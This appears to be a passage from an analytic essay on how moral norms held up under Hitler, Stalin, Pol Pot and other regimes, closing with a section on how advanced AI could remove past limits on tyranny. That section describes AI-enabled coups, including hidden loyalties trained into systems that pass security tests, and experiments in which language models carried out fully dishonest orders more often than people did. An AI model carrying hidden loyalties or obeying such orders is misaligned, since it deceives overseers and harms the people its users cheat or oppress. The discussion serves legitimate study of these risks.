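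In mid-1988 the government lifted the age limit, and Hun Sen, the prime minister, toured the country apologising for its "mistakes" towards religion. Cultural Survival's contributor had seen only one monk under 50 on a visit that year, but saw many young ones in May 1989. Some may have wanted to avoid the army, because the government later barred men from ordination until they had served three years. Hun Sen began to speak proudly of how Heng Samrin, the party leader, and Chea Sim, the head of the National Assembly, had once been monks. All three had also held posts under the Khmer Rouge. They fit Arendt's description of people who exchange one set of values for another much better than the villagers who rebuilt the temples do.

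### The former staff of S-21

For *The Lingering Effects of Thought Reform*, Kanavou and Path interviewed a handful of people in 2009 and 2010 who had worked at the S-21 prison and were among the Khmer Rouge's most thoroughly trained servants. The interviewees included two guards, a chief guard, an interrogator and a medic. Kanavou and Path also read former staff's testimony from the ECCC trial of Duch, the prison's director. They conclude that the staff's habit of obedience and lack of empathy for the prisoners had lasted for thirty years.

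Chun Phal, who had been a guard at 15, said that guilt exists only when a person is not under threat. Sek Dan, the medic, said of Duch's actions, "Of course, the actions were wrong, immoral", but thought Duch was not guilty if he had only followed orders. Several interviewees thought Duch's sentence was too long. When the interviewers asked whether they had ever thought of opposing a policy, they usually answered that people should follow whatever the government laid down.

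The former staff sometimes told the court one thing and the interviewers another. Him Huy, the chief guard, told Kanavou and Path in June 2009 that Duch had once asked him whether he would dare to kill, and that he had clubbed a prisoner with an iron bar. Two months later he denied in court taking part in any killing. Larch Mean, the interrogator, testified that he had not believed the prisoners were enemies. Less than a year later he told the interviewers that there had been "many real hidden enemies" and more bad people than good among the prisoners, and he called the work "kind of a boring job".

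Larch Mean's second statement is good evidence of a belief that outlived the regime, because he no longer needed to please anyone by making it. The case for lasting obedience is weaker. Kanavou and Path spoke to very few people, all of whom had strong reasons to blame their superiors, and did not ask the same questions of Cambodians of similar age and schooling who had never worked for the Khmer Rouge. Respect for rank was already common in Cambodia before 1975. Sek Dan's answer also shows that he had not lost the old rule, since he knew the killing was wrong and used his orders to excuse the killer.

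Chun Phal told nobody about his work at S-21 until researchers found him, and even then he did not want his family to know. Former staff were relieved after testifying because they then knew they would not be prosecuted. The tribunal convicted only three people, and thousands of others who had worked for the regime lived among survivors who often did not know what they had done. Their silence suggests that they expected to be condemned, so the public norm against killing must have been in force again. Staying silent also meant that they rarely had to explain themselves.

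### Votes and trust near the killing fields

The economists Mathias Iwanowsky and Andreas Madestam used records of mass graves to compare Cambodian communities that had suffered more and less under the Khmer Rouge. Because the worst-hit places might already have differed from the others, Iwanowsky and Madestam relied on rainfall between 1975 and 1979. Good rain produced a better rice crop, and the regime sent more forced labourers to productive areas, where more people then died. The weather in those years was a matter of chance, so later differences between wetter and drier places are more likely to come from the violence.

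In places with more deaths, people later voted more for the opposition and expressed stronger support for democratic values. They also trusted others less and took less part in community life. These findings are compatible, since a person whose neighbours informed on him might well want a government he can vote out, and might also avoid joining the village committee. The method would be misleading if rainfall in those years affected places other than through the deaths, for example by leaving the survivors better fed.

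*The Long-Term Effects of Genocide on Antisocial Preferences* (2022), by Lata Gangadharan and colleagues, reports on experiments in which Cambodians made decisions about real money. Those who had directly experienced the violence as children or adolescents behaved more antisocially decades later. Hunger, bereavement or the party's teaching could each have caused this. As in the Soviet studies, people may have become mistrustful because of what the regime did to them, without believing what it taught.

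### How each regime's end affected recovery

Family life, worship and the ordinary ban on killing returned quickly because they required little more than for the government to stop interfering or ordering killings. Attitudes to former enemies and trust in strangers took decades to improve, where they improved at all. Governments could not order people to trust neighbours who had informed on them.

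The way each regime fell also determined who judged it. In western Germany, the victors had no reason to protect the Nazi leaders and published the evidence within months. The Soviet Communist Party judged itself, so the public heard about murdered communists in 1956 but could not openly discuss the famine until the late 1980s. In Cambodia, the new rulers included former Khmer Rouge officers, and the Khmer Rouge fought on from the Thai border until the late 1990s. Pol Pot had been dead for over a decade when the first trial at the ECCC, the UN-backed tribunal, began in 2009, thirty years after the regime fell.

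None of the three cases shows how long the new norms would have lasted undisturbed. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime after twelve years and Pol Pot's after less than four, and the Soviet regime softened after twenty-five years, when Stalin died. Two years after Germany's catastrophic defeat, 68 percent of young adults still called National Socialism a good idea. Had Germany won, support would probably have grown each year as older citizens died. A regime that technology protected from both invasion and its leader's death would have had time for this to happen.

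The Soviet campaign for atheism was the longest of these programmes, though even Stalin interrupted it by reopening churches during the war. Until the late 1980s, the state taught about three generations of children that there was no God. In surveys analysed by the Pew Research Center, 31 percent of Russian adults called themselves Orthodox Christians in 1991 and 72 percent did in 2008. Over the same period, the share who attended church at least monthly rose from about 2 percent to about 7 percent.

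## Do the cases show that widely held attitudes are fragile?

People who cite Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge as a warning usually have a general argument in mind. It goes roughly like this:

1. Before each regime took power, nearly everyone in the country agreed that it is wrong to kill innocent people.
2. Within a few years this attitude gave way.
3. It gave way because a small group gained control of the government, the courts, the schools and the press.
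4. Attitudes that are equally widespread elsewhere would therefore give way too, if a small group gained the same control.

An attitude is fragile if it gives way under slight pressure, so giving way under extreme pressure doesn't show that it was fragile. Cambodians obeyed under threat of death, whereas a German who dropped a Jewish friend in 1933 was usually avoiding nothing worse than embarrassment or a missed promotion. Most of the evidence for fragility therefore comes from Germany, with some from Soviet volunteers such as Lev Kopelev.

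### How broad was the agreement?

Nearly everyone in the three countries would have agreed that killing innocent people is wrong, but it is less clear whom they thought this covered. Long before Hitler, the rule against killing protected Europeans far more reliably than it protected Africans. In October 1904 a German general, Lothar von Trotha, ordered his troops to shoot any Herero they found inside the borders of German South West Africa, now Namibia. Most of the Herero died, many of thirst in the desert. Social Democrats in the Reichstag condemned the war, and Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, but the Kaiser decorated von Trotha the following year.

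Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, uses Germany in 1900 as a warning against optimism about moral progress. He grants that it was a colonial power with widespread antisemitism and harsh policies towards Poles, but suspects that an average German would have thought it very unlikely that the country would commit atrocities on the scale of the 1940s. He is probably right, and this is a good reason to distrust our own confidence about the future. It is weaker evidence that widely held attitudes are fragile, since Germans may have failed to foresee the atrocities partly because they overrated their existing morals.

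The objection to murder gave way in conduct in all three countries and largely in public norms, but only partly in private convictions. All three governments lied about their killing, so their leaders evidently doubted that the public had stopped objecting to murder.

### Four readings of the change

There are at least four ways to read what happened to people's attitudes, and they lead to different predictions.

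| Reading | What we should find during the regime | What we should find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions were replaced | People approve of the killing openly, and leaders have little need to lie | The new beliefs last for years |
| The moral circle shrank while the rules stayed | People still protest when the victims belong to their own group | The killing stops, but contempt for the victims' group lasts |
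| Convictions survived in silence | People obey in public, and grumble, pray or help others in secret | Old practices return as soon as the threat lifts |
| The attitudes had never been so broad | People join in most readily where hostility was already strong | The victims' group is about as unpopular as it was before the regime |

The idea of a shrinking moral circle fits Germany best. Catholics who objected to the murder of asylum patients made no comparable protest when the deportations of Jews began, and after the war many Germans who condemned killing still opposed equal rights for Jews. It is hard to rule out that the circle had been small all along, since there was no representative polling of Germans in the 1920s and Nazi propaganda worked better in places with a history of antisemitism. But in 1932 Jews were other Germans' colleagues, fellow club members and wives. Many Germans who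 had accepted them as such shut them out over the next few years, which was a real change even if Germans had been less accepting to begin with than people like to remember.

Most Cambodians seem to have kept their earlier attitudes but stopped voicing them, and so do the tens of millions of Soviet citizens who went on believing in God. New attitudes seem to have replaced the old ones in some of the people whom the regimes reached young, or who joined early and by choice.

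The attitudes themselves were as fragile as the argument claims only if people replaced their convictions. If the moral circle shrank, people kept the rule against killing but easily changed their minds about whom it covered. If people kept their convictions but stayed silent, those convictions were very durable but protected hardly anyone. If the attitudes had never been broad, there was less to change. For a family on a deportation lorry, it made no difference whether the neighbours had changed their minds or were keeping quiet. The cases are better evidence that widespread attitudes give people little protection against a determined government than that such attitudes are easy to change.

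### How often do such regimes kill?

Writers on moral collapse choose these three regimes because they ended in atrocity, which makes the cases a poor way to find out how common that outcome is. In *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel found that 141 of 432 state regimes, about a third, had committed democide, his word for murder by a government. To compare these regimes with others, he kept all 141 in his sample but only 73 of the remaining 291. The sample suited his purpose, but anyone who mistook it for a cross-section would think that two-thirds of governments commit murder. A sample limited to the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot is more skewed still, because all three committed it.

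To estimate the risk of mass killing, we need a sample of similar regimes chosen without regard to whether they killed. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, examined 85 leaders who held power between 1955 and 2004 after leading a revolution. Each had made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, official ideology and relations between religion and the state. Almost none governed a democracy. During those years, 41 genocides or politicides (mass killings of people for their politics or place in society) began worldwide, 18 of them under revolutionary leaders. At most about a fifth of the 85 leaders therefore started one, and the share is smaller if any leader started more than one.

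About half of the 85 had what Kim calls an exclusionary ideology, one that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Even if this group started all 18 killings, most of its members started none.

Other researchers have looked at countries already in crisis. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) covers 126 internal wars and collapses of government, 35 of which led to genocide or politicide. Perkoski and Chenoweth's *Preventing Mass Killings* (2017) covers popular uprisings with "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing the government. Governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of these uprisings, and were less likely to do so when the protesters were nonviolent.

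| Group of cases | Share with killing | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| State regimes (Rummel) | 141 of 432 (33%) | Democide, including small totals |
| Revolutionary leaders, 1955–2004 (Kim) | At most 18 of 85 (21%) | Genocide or politicide |
| Internal wars and collapses of government, 1955–97 (*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*) | 35 of 126 (28%) | Genocide or politicide |
| Maximalist uprisings (Perkoski and Chenoweth) | Just under half | At least 1,000 civilians killed |

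These groups overlap and the definitions differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Kim's count also leaves out anything the leaders he studied did before 1955. But mass killing was the less common outcome in every group.

Genocide and politicide were still far more common under revolutionary leaders than under others. After allowing for war, instability, income and type of government, Kim estimates that a revolutionary leader had a 1.3 percent chance of starting a genocide or politicide in any given year, compared with 0.3 percent for other leaders. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of starting one within twenty years would be about 23 percent for a revolutionary leader and 6 percent for any other leader.

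The data on mass killing have a further bias. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) notes that critics have faulted earlier datasets for leaving out attempts that failed or were prevented. Some of these may be cases in which officials or the public refused to go along, and leaving them out makes moral resistance look weaker than it was.

### Italy, Spain and China

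People can give up their moral norms under a dictator who never orders a massacre, so a low rate of mass killing does not show that moral attitudes usually hold. Benito Mussolini became prime minister of Italy in October 1922 and was a dictator within about four years. In 1931 his government required university professors to swear loyalty to Fascism, and only about a dozen of more than 1,200 refused. In 1938 it expelled Jews from schools, universities and public employment. Other scholars took the vacant chairs, as they had in Germany. The writer Massimo Bontempelli, a rare exception, turned down the chair of a Jewish professor of literature.

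Mussolini's special political court had only 31 people executed between 1927 and 1943, and Italy did not hand over its Jews until Germany occupied much of the country in September 1943. Italians abandoned public norms about as easily as Germans did, but there was much less killing within Italy because the government did not ask for it.

Fascist forces killed on a much larger scale in Africa. In the early 1930s they drove about 100,000 people in eastern Libya into camps, where tens of thousands died. After an attempt to kill the Italian viceroy in February 1937, soldiers and Fascist Blackshirts murdered thousands of people in Addis Ababa in three days. As in German South West Africa, there is little sign that the killers had ever included Africans in their moral circle.

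In Spain, Francisco Franco's side killed roughly 100,000 people away from the battlefield during the civil war of 1936–39, and executed about 20,000 or more after its victory. Supporters of the elected Republic killed about 50,000, mostly in the first months, when the government had lost control to armed militias. Rummel, who expected governments to murder more people as their power over society grew, describes the "marginally democratic" Republic as an odd point on his graph. Under Franco, who ruled until 1975, executions fell from thousands a year to a handful, although he faced hardly more checks on his power in 1960 than in 1940.

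Mao Zedong's China gives more support to the idea that old norms are fragile. The Communists took power in 1949, and by the party's own figures they executed about 712,000 people as counter-revolutionaries in the early 1950s. Mao suggested quotas for the executions, set per thousand inhabitants. A famine that followed from his economic policies killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. In August 1966, as the Cultural Revolution began, pupils at an elite girls' school in Beijing beat their deputy head, Bian Zhongyun, to death. Many of the pupils were daughters of senior officials, and nobody is known to have ordered them to kill her. The authorities had told the police not to interfere with such students, who by an official count killed 1,772 people in the city that August and September.

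Respect for teachers was among the oldest norms in China. But these girls were born around the time of the revolution and attended the new regime's schools, so their behaviour is better evidence of what a regime can do with children than of how quickly adults abandon what they believe.

### Was concentrated power the cause?

Hitler had controlled Germany's institutions for more than six years before systematic killing began with the invasion of Poland, so war was apparently an important cause of the killing. But in the Soviet Union, the deportations of 1930, the famine and the executions of 1937–38 all took place in peacetime.

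In Kim's data, war and revolutionary leaders each appear to raise the risk of genocide or politicide. The yearly chance rises from 0.3 to 1.7 percent with a civil conflict and from 0.5 to 3 percent with a war between states. Revolutionary leaders were more dangerous than others in peacetime too. Leaders who took power irregularly, such as by a coup, but did not remake society were not clearly more dangerous than leaders who came to power normally, so seizing power alone does not seem to be enough to raise the risk.

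Economic hardship may make people less willing to include outsiders. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer discusses a theory by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell that hostility to outsiders is a trait people develop or suppress depending on their surroundings. In safe and prosperous conditions, people can extend concern to strangers, disabled people and animals. When conditions are harsh, or enough people believe they are, people exclude outsiders. This would explain why the Nazis gained votes in the Depression, and why West Germans became more tolerant as they grew richer.

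The Depression alone cannot explain Germany's moral regression. About a quarter of American workers were also unemployed in 1933, but the United States kept its constitution. Mass unemployment in Germany had largely disappeared by 1937, while the government was intensifying its persecution of Jews. Buchanan and Powell can answer that people respond to the threats they believe in, real or not. If so, control of the press matters a great deal, because it lets a government keep people feeling threatened after the danger has passed. But that answer also makes the theory difficult to test, since almost any persecution comes with stories about a threat.

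The evidence for ideology is stronger. In Kim's data, only revolutionary leaders with exclusionary ideologies were clearly more likely to commit mass killing. David Althaus and his co-authors, in an essay on ideological fanaticism, also emphasize movements that divide the world into good and evil and believe any means are justified to defeat the enemy. They argue that a regime run by such a movement can preserve or even improve its technology while moral reflection decays. They think the best protections are the separation of powers, the rule of law and universal rights. On this account, the main danger is a convinced minority with nothing to stop it, which can succeed even if most people hold their moral views sincerely. This fits well with the reservists who shot Jews at Józefów, many of them reluctantly.

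Liberal states have also helped fanatics elsewhere. In 1965–66 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million communists and supposed communists, with American encouragement. Althaus and his co-authors regard this as anti-communist fanaticism, and point out that American officials had to hide such operations because they violated their country's principles. This is a fair answer, but the secrecy also shows that officials can evade these safeguards when the victims are far away.

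In *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020), the political scientist Eelco van der Maat doubts that ideology explains the timing of mass killing. He notes that researchers may call a leader radical because he killed many people, which would make the link between radicalism and killing partly circular. (The same worry applies to Rummel's measure of totalitarian power.) He also wonders why a leader who cared mainly about his vision would begin something as risky as mass killing before he was secure in power.

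Van der Maat explains mass killing as a way for a leader to weaken rivals he can't remove directly. The leader orders violence against some other group, and local officials have to help or refuse, which shows him whose side they are on. He rewards those who help, and his rivals lose their supporters and become easier to purge. Pol Pot, for instance, took the most rice from the north-west, a rival's territory, and people there starved. *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (van der Maat 2024) goes further and argues that mass killing is not ideological at all.

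Elite rivalry explains a good deal about Cambodia and some of Stalin's purges, but it doesn't explain the Holocaust well, because by 1941 Hitler had no rival whom he needed to weaken by murdering Jews. The theory also covers only mass killings aimed at people in areas the government securely controlled. About 60 percent of the episodes since 1950 in van der Maat's data fall outside that group, and much of that violence was part of a war against guerrillas.

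Rummel sums up his view as "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely". He found that domestic killing rose steadily from democracies through authoritarian regimes to totalitarian ones. The correlation between a regime's total power and its domestic killing was 0.50, so power on its own accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Regime type helps predict the start of democide as Rummel defines it, but generally not the start of genocide and politicide, which Kim defines more narrowly.

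Concentrated power allowed the three regimes to kill on the scale they did, because nobody could vote the leaders out or stop them in court. It does not explain why a leader would want to kill so many people. Mussolini, and Franco in his later years, had the power to kill many more of their own citizens than they did.

### Did the same habits carry good norms and bad ones?

Hanno Sauer is more optimistic than most writers on this subject. He argues that social change tends towards moral improvement, because people learn from one another and societies keep what works in their laws, customs and organisations. He does not claim that progress is guaranteed, since societies can improve in one respect while getting worse in another, and can get stuck on a bad path. He adds that some of what counts as progress only reverses an earlier decline. The end of Nazi rule would be an example.

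Sauer thinks moral progress happens mainly in institutions and much less in individual minds. He thinks Buchanan and Powell concede too much when they make concern for outsiders depend on comfortable conditions, because that concern would then fail where people need it most. He prefers institutions that work even when people feel little sympathy for one another. No generation can invent a whole morality, so people have to copy and trust what they inherit. Sauer admits that this requires traits that look like vices in an individual, such as conformity, deference and obedience.

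Hannah Arendt blamed the collapse in Germany on people's habit of following rules without examining them. If Sauer is right, this habit is normally useful, because the rules contain more knowledge than any one person has. But people with this habit will also follow the rules after someone has rewritten them. The German officials who collected their grandparents' baptismal certificates in 1933 were behaving much as they had when the same offices treated Jews as equals. Sauer's account makes the speed of the change easier to understand, but it also implies that relying on institutions to preserve moral progress is more dangerous than he suggests.

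The three regimes do not refute his claim about the long run, because a trend over centuries can be upward even if a country murders millions of its people during that time. He uses Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long" as a motto, and Pol Pot's government did last less than four years. But foreign armies removed both Pol Pot and Hitler, and the Soviet Communist Party held power for more than seventy years.

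### Are newer moral concerns weaker still?

If even the ban on killing one's neighbours gave way, newer and less widespread concerns, such as those for animals, foreigners or future generations, would seem likely to give way sooner. The order of events in Germany gives this some support. The government openly abolished equal citizenship for Jews, which was only about sixty years old, within three years of taking power. It broke the ancient ban on murder later and in secret. In May 1933 students looted the Berlin institute of Magnus Hirschfeld, a doctor who campaigned for a still newer cause, the repeal of the law against sex between men.

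But the Nazis advanced one fairly new concern, the protection of animals. On 24 November 1933 Hitler's cabinet passed a national law that made it a crime to torment an animal unnecessarily or mistreat it roughly, punishable by up to two years in prison. The law protected animals for their own sake, whereas earlier national law had mainly punished cruelty that offended onlookers. It banned force-feeding poultry and tearing the legs off live frogs. German campaigners had been asking for stronger laws for decades, and the Federal Republic kept this one in force until 1972.

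The government gave up very little by passing the law, and it made exceptions where it might have had to give up more. In August 1933 Hermann Göring, the prime minister of Prussia, had threatened to send people who experimented on live animals to concentration camps, but the November law let licensed institutes continue their experiments. The regime had also used concern for animals against Jews when it banned kosher slaughter in April 1933. In May 1942 it forbade Jews to keep pets, and the diarist Victor Klemperer and his wife had a vet put their cat down.

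Whether a norm survives seems to depend less on its age than on whether it gets in the rulers' way. Stalin's government withdrew legal abortion because it wanted more births, but kept women in schools and factories because it wanted their labour. A newer norm is probably easier for a dictator to abolish if he has a reason to, since fewer people will object. If he has no such reason, he may leave it alone or even adopt it to look humane.

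Newer moral concerns can also fail without a dictator. Vinding describes two early advocates for animals. Lewis Gompertz published his *Moral Inquiries* in 1824, and J. Howard Moore predicted in 1906 that his views would one day be "Public Opinion and Law". Both seem to have expected the treatment of animals to improve, and neither foresaw factory farming. Sauer points out that millions of people now take animal rights seriously, while farms treat more animals worse than ever. Companies and shoppers in democracies built this industry because they cared more about cheap meat than about how the animals lived.

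## What would advanced AI change?

Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot relied on other people to guard, shoot, inform and keep files. They could never be sure what those people believed, and death or a foreign army eventually removed each of them. Advanced AI might weaken all of these limits. The term here means computer systems that could do most of the work people do, including planning, policing and fighting. Nobody has yet put such systems in charge of a state, so much of this section is a forecast, although experiments with existing AI give some evidence about obedience and persuasion.

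### Ruling without willing people

The three regimes needed few willing killers, but many more people to grow food, run trains and fill the army. This gave ordinary people some bargaining power. Stalin retreated for a few months in 1930 partly because he feared for the spring sowing, and the Nazis left Bishop Galen alone because they wanted Westphalia's support in the war. Soldiers can also refuse orders at the decisive moment. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

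Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that a tiny group or even one person might in future seize power without such help. They think it could happen in an established democracy, and they describe three routes:

- A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
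- Somebody at an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into a system, which passes its security tests and goes into military use.
- A few insiders have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and they use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

AI soldiers would also differ from human ones in how they refuse orders. At Józefów some policemen dropped out, and the officers fetched another company to replace them. Copies of one AI system are likely to behave much alike, so if the system reliably refuses to fire on a crowd, the commander can't replace it with more willing copies. But if the system obeys, no copy will refuse first and make it easier for others to do the same. Whether AI soldiers refuse therefore depends largely on how developers train the system and who can retrain it.

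Regimes also needed informers. The Gestapo depended on tips, many of them from people with private grudges. AI that read everyone's messages could replace many of these informers. It might also find the people who would object first. In Granovetter's threshold model, arresting them can keep everyone else silent. The system would make mistakes, but a regime might accept them, as Stalin's police did when they arrested people to meet quotas.

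### What developers tell their models to refuse

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train their systems not to assist coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and give access to the most capable ones to several bodies that can watch one another. Some companies have published rules relevant to the first proposal.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, the constitution tells Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’*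 (2026) reports that the constitution also forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes a somewhat different approach. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for model behaviour, includes "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights that rule out using its models for genocide, persecution or mass surveillance. But according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality for everyone. In *Our principles*, chief executive Altman (2026) asks who will hold power in future, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the statement as opposing the concentration of power in a few companies. However, a statement of company principles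 does not specify how a model should respond to an order from a general.

The Anthropic rule is closer to what the coup report recommends, but its reach is uncertain. Anthropic has said that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* concludes that the document therefore does not govern the models the company supplies to the US Department of Defense. If so, the rule does not apply where a coup would be most dangerous. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) objects that calling the document a constitution obscures who has power over the AI's behaviour and who answers for it. Anthropic can rewrite the rules, and they do not bind a government that trains its own model.

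### Do machines carry out dishonest orders more often than people?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, testing both the people who give orders and the people or machines that receive them. In most of the experiments, participants saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six US cents for each, depending on the number they reported. They could lie and report a six every time.

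When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others had a simple computer program report for them. Of those who had to write out the number it should report for each roll, about 75 percent were honest. Of those who trained it by choosing examples of honest or dishonest reports, about half were. When participants only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. Many people who would not lie themselves, or write a rule that told the program to lie, were willing to set a goal that produced lies. In the same way, a minister could tell an AI system to minimise unrest without ordering an arrest.

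The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for an agent who would report on their behalf. They gave the instructions to 975 people and to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write answers and follow written requests. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. In a second task, people could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the institute that led the research, gives the rates at which each kind of agent carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible:

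| Task | People | GPT-4 (an OpenAI model) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also carried out most of the fully dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues tried adding reminders against cheating. A general message about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4 but much less well on the other three. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message worked best. This method is of little use against a dictator, because he would be the user and is unlikely to add such a ban to his orders.

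These results show that developers cannot assume a model will refuse a dishonest order just because many people would. They are weaker evidence about how a model would act in a coup. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Cheating for a few cents is also very different from shooting a crowd, and a model may have had much more training against assisting violence than against misreporting dice rolls.

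The human results are just as hard to extend to atrocities. In the die-roll task, more than half of the people refused to cheat for a stranger. At Józefów, only a small minority of the policemen refused or avoided shooting, although the order was far worse. The policemen were with comrades, in wartime, after nine years of propaganda, while the people in the experiment sat alone at a computer. Machines may be more obedient than people in an online study but no more obedient than men in a police battalion.

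### Persuading a whole population

Past regimes tried to persuade as well as coerce, with mixed results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better AI might be at persuasion. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared each group with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

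| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No human persuader did better than the AI's average once the researchers had allowed for chance. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for talking to the AI.

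The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

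Persuasive AI would have been useful to the Soviet agitators of 1933. A doubter such as Lev Kopelev had to explain the starving villages to himself, with some help from a newspaper. An AI could have answered every doubt he typed, at any hour, with twenty false figures about the harvest. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems do not tire and can contact a person as often as persuasion requires.

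It is much less clear that such conversations could produce lasting belief. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again surveyed the participants in the opinion experiments, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months before. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

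A regime would repeat these conversations, but nobody yet knows what effect repetition has. Suppose, as an illustration, that each citizen has one such conversation a month and that the effect fades by the same proportion every month. If each conversation only restores the original effect, opinion never moves by more than 13 points. If each adds as much as the first did, the total approaches 74 points, which is more than most people's opinions have room to move. The experiments are compatible with either result, or with later conversations persuading less because people get bored.

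They also differ from indoctrination in ways that could make it more or less effective than they suggest. Participants could read opposing views as soon as the study ended, whereas a dictator can ban them. The participants were also adults, and the Nazis seem to have had their most lasting effect on people who were children at the time. On the other hand, these people had volunteered to talk, trusted the setting and were discussing ordinary policies, not being asked to accept that their neighbours had no rights. Nazi radio propaganda, which came closer to that, backfired in places with little history of antisemitism.

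Some of the published rules try to limit persuasion by AI. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only through evidence, sound argument and accurate appeals to emotion or interest, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. This rule covers Claude's own sincere assertions, while persuasive essays that users request fall under separate rules about avoiding harm. OpenAI has promised not to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective through system messages, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. These promises matter because, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn, the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

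A dictator may not need better persuasion anyway, since fear or indifference was usually enough for the three regimes.

### Could a regime last for ever?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another Forethought publication, that AI could remove the things that ended past regimes. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in society may still change, but only within a narrower range.

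MacAskill summarises their argument about institutions in steps. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI control of the state, or builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone making machines that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or attack can destroy them all.
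4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original copy to check that their aims have stayed the same.

The last step is meant to solve the problem of succession. Stalin had no way to ensure that his officials would stay loyal after he died, so he could not stop Khrushchev from denouncing him. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who in the 1950s could copy his mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a ruler would not die, and none of his colleagues would have different ideas.

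Rebellion might also disappear because rulers could have subjects designed to support them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A future dictator's subjects would probably not secretly resent him, in MacAskill's view, because someone would have designed them to approve of him. He adds that such a state would not need to spy on people it knew would never rebel. In Kuran's terms, public and private preferences would be the same, so no hidden opposition could suddenly emerge.

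The Hitler Youth and the Khmer Rouge's child units crudely attempted something similar, but most Germans born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when researchers surveyed them decades later. MacAskill's argument depends on replacing this unreliable teaching with something close to engineering.

A regime would also have to survive its foreign enemies. MacAskill thinks a single state could dominate the world after AGI, because a small lead in AI might quickly grow into a decisive one. If no state did, weapons might still come to favour defenders so heavily that no state could conquer another, and each government could keep what it held.

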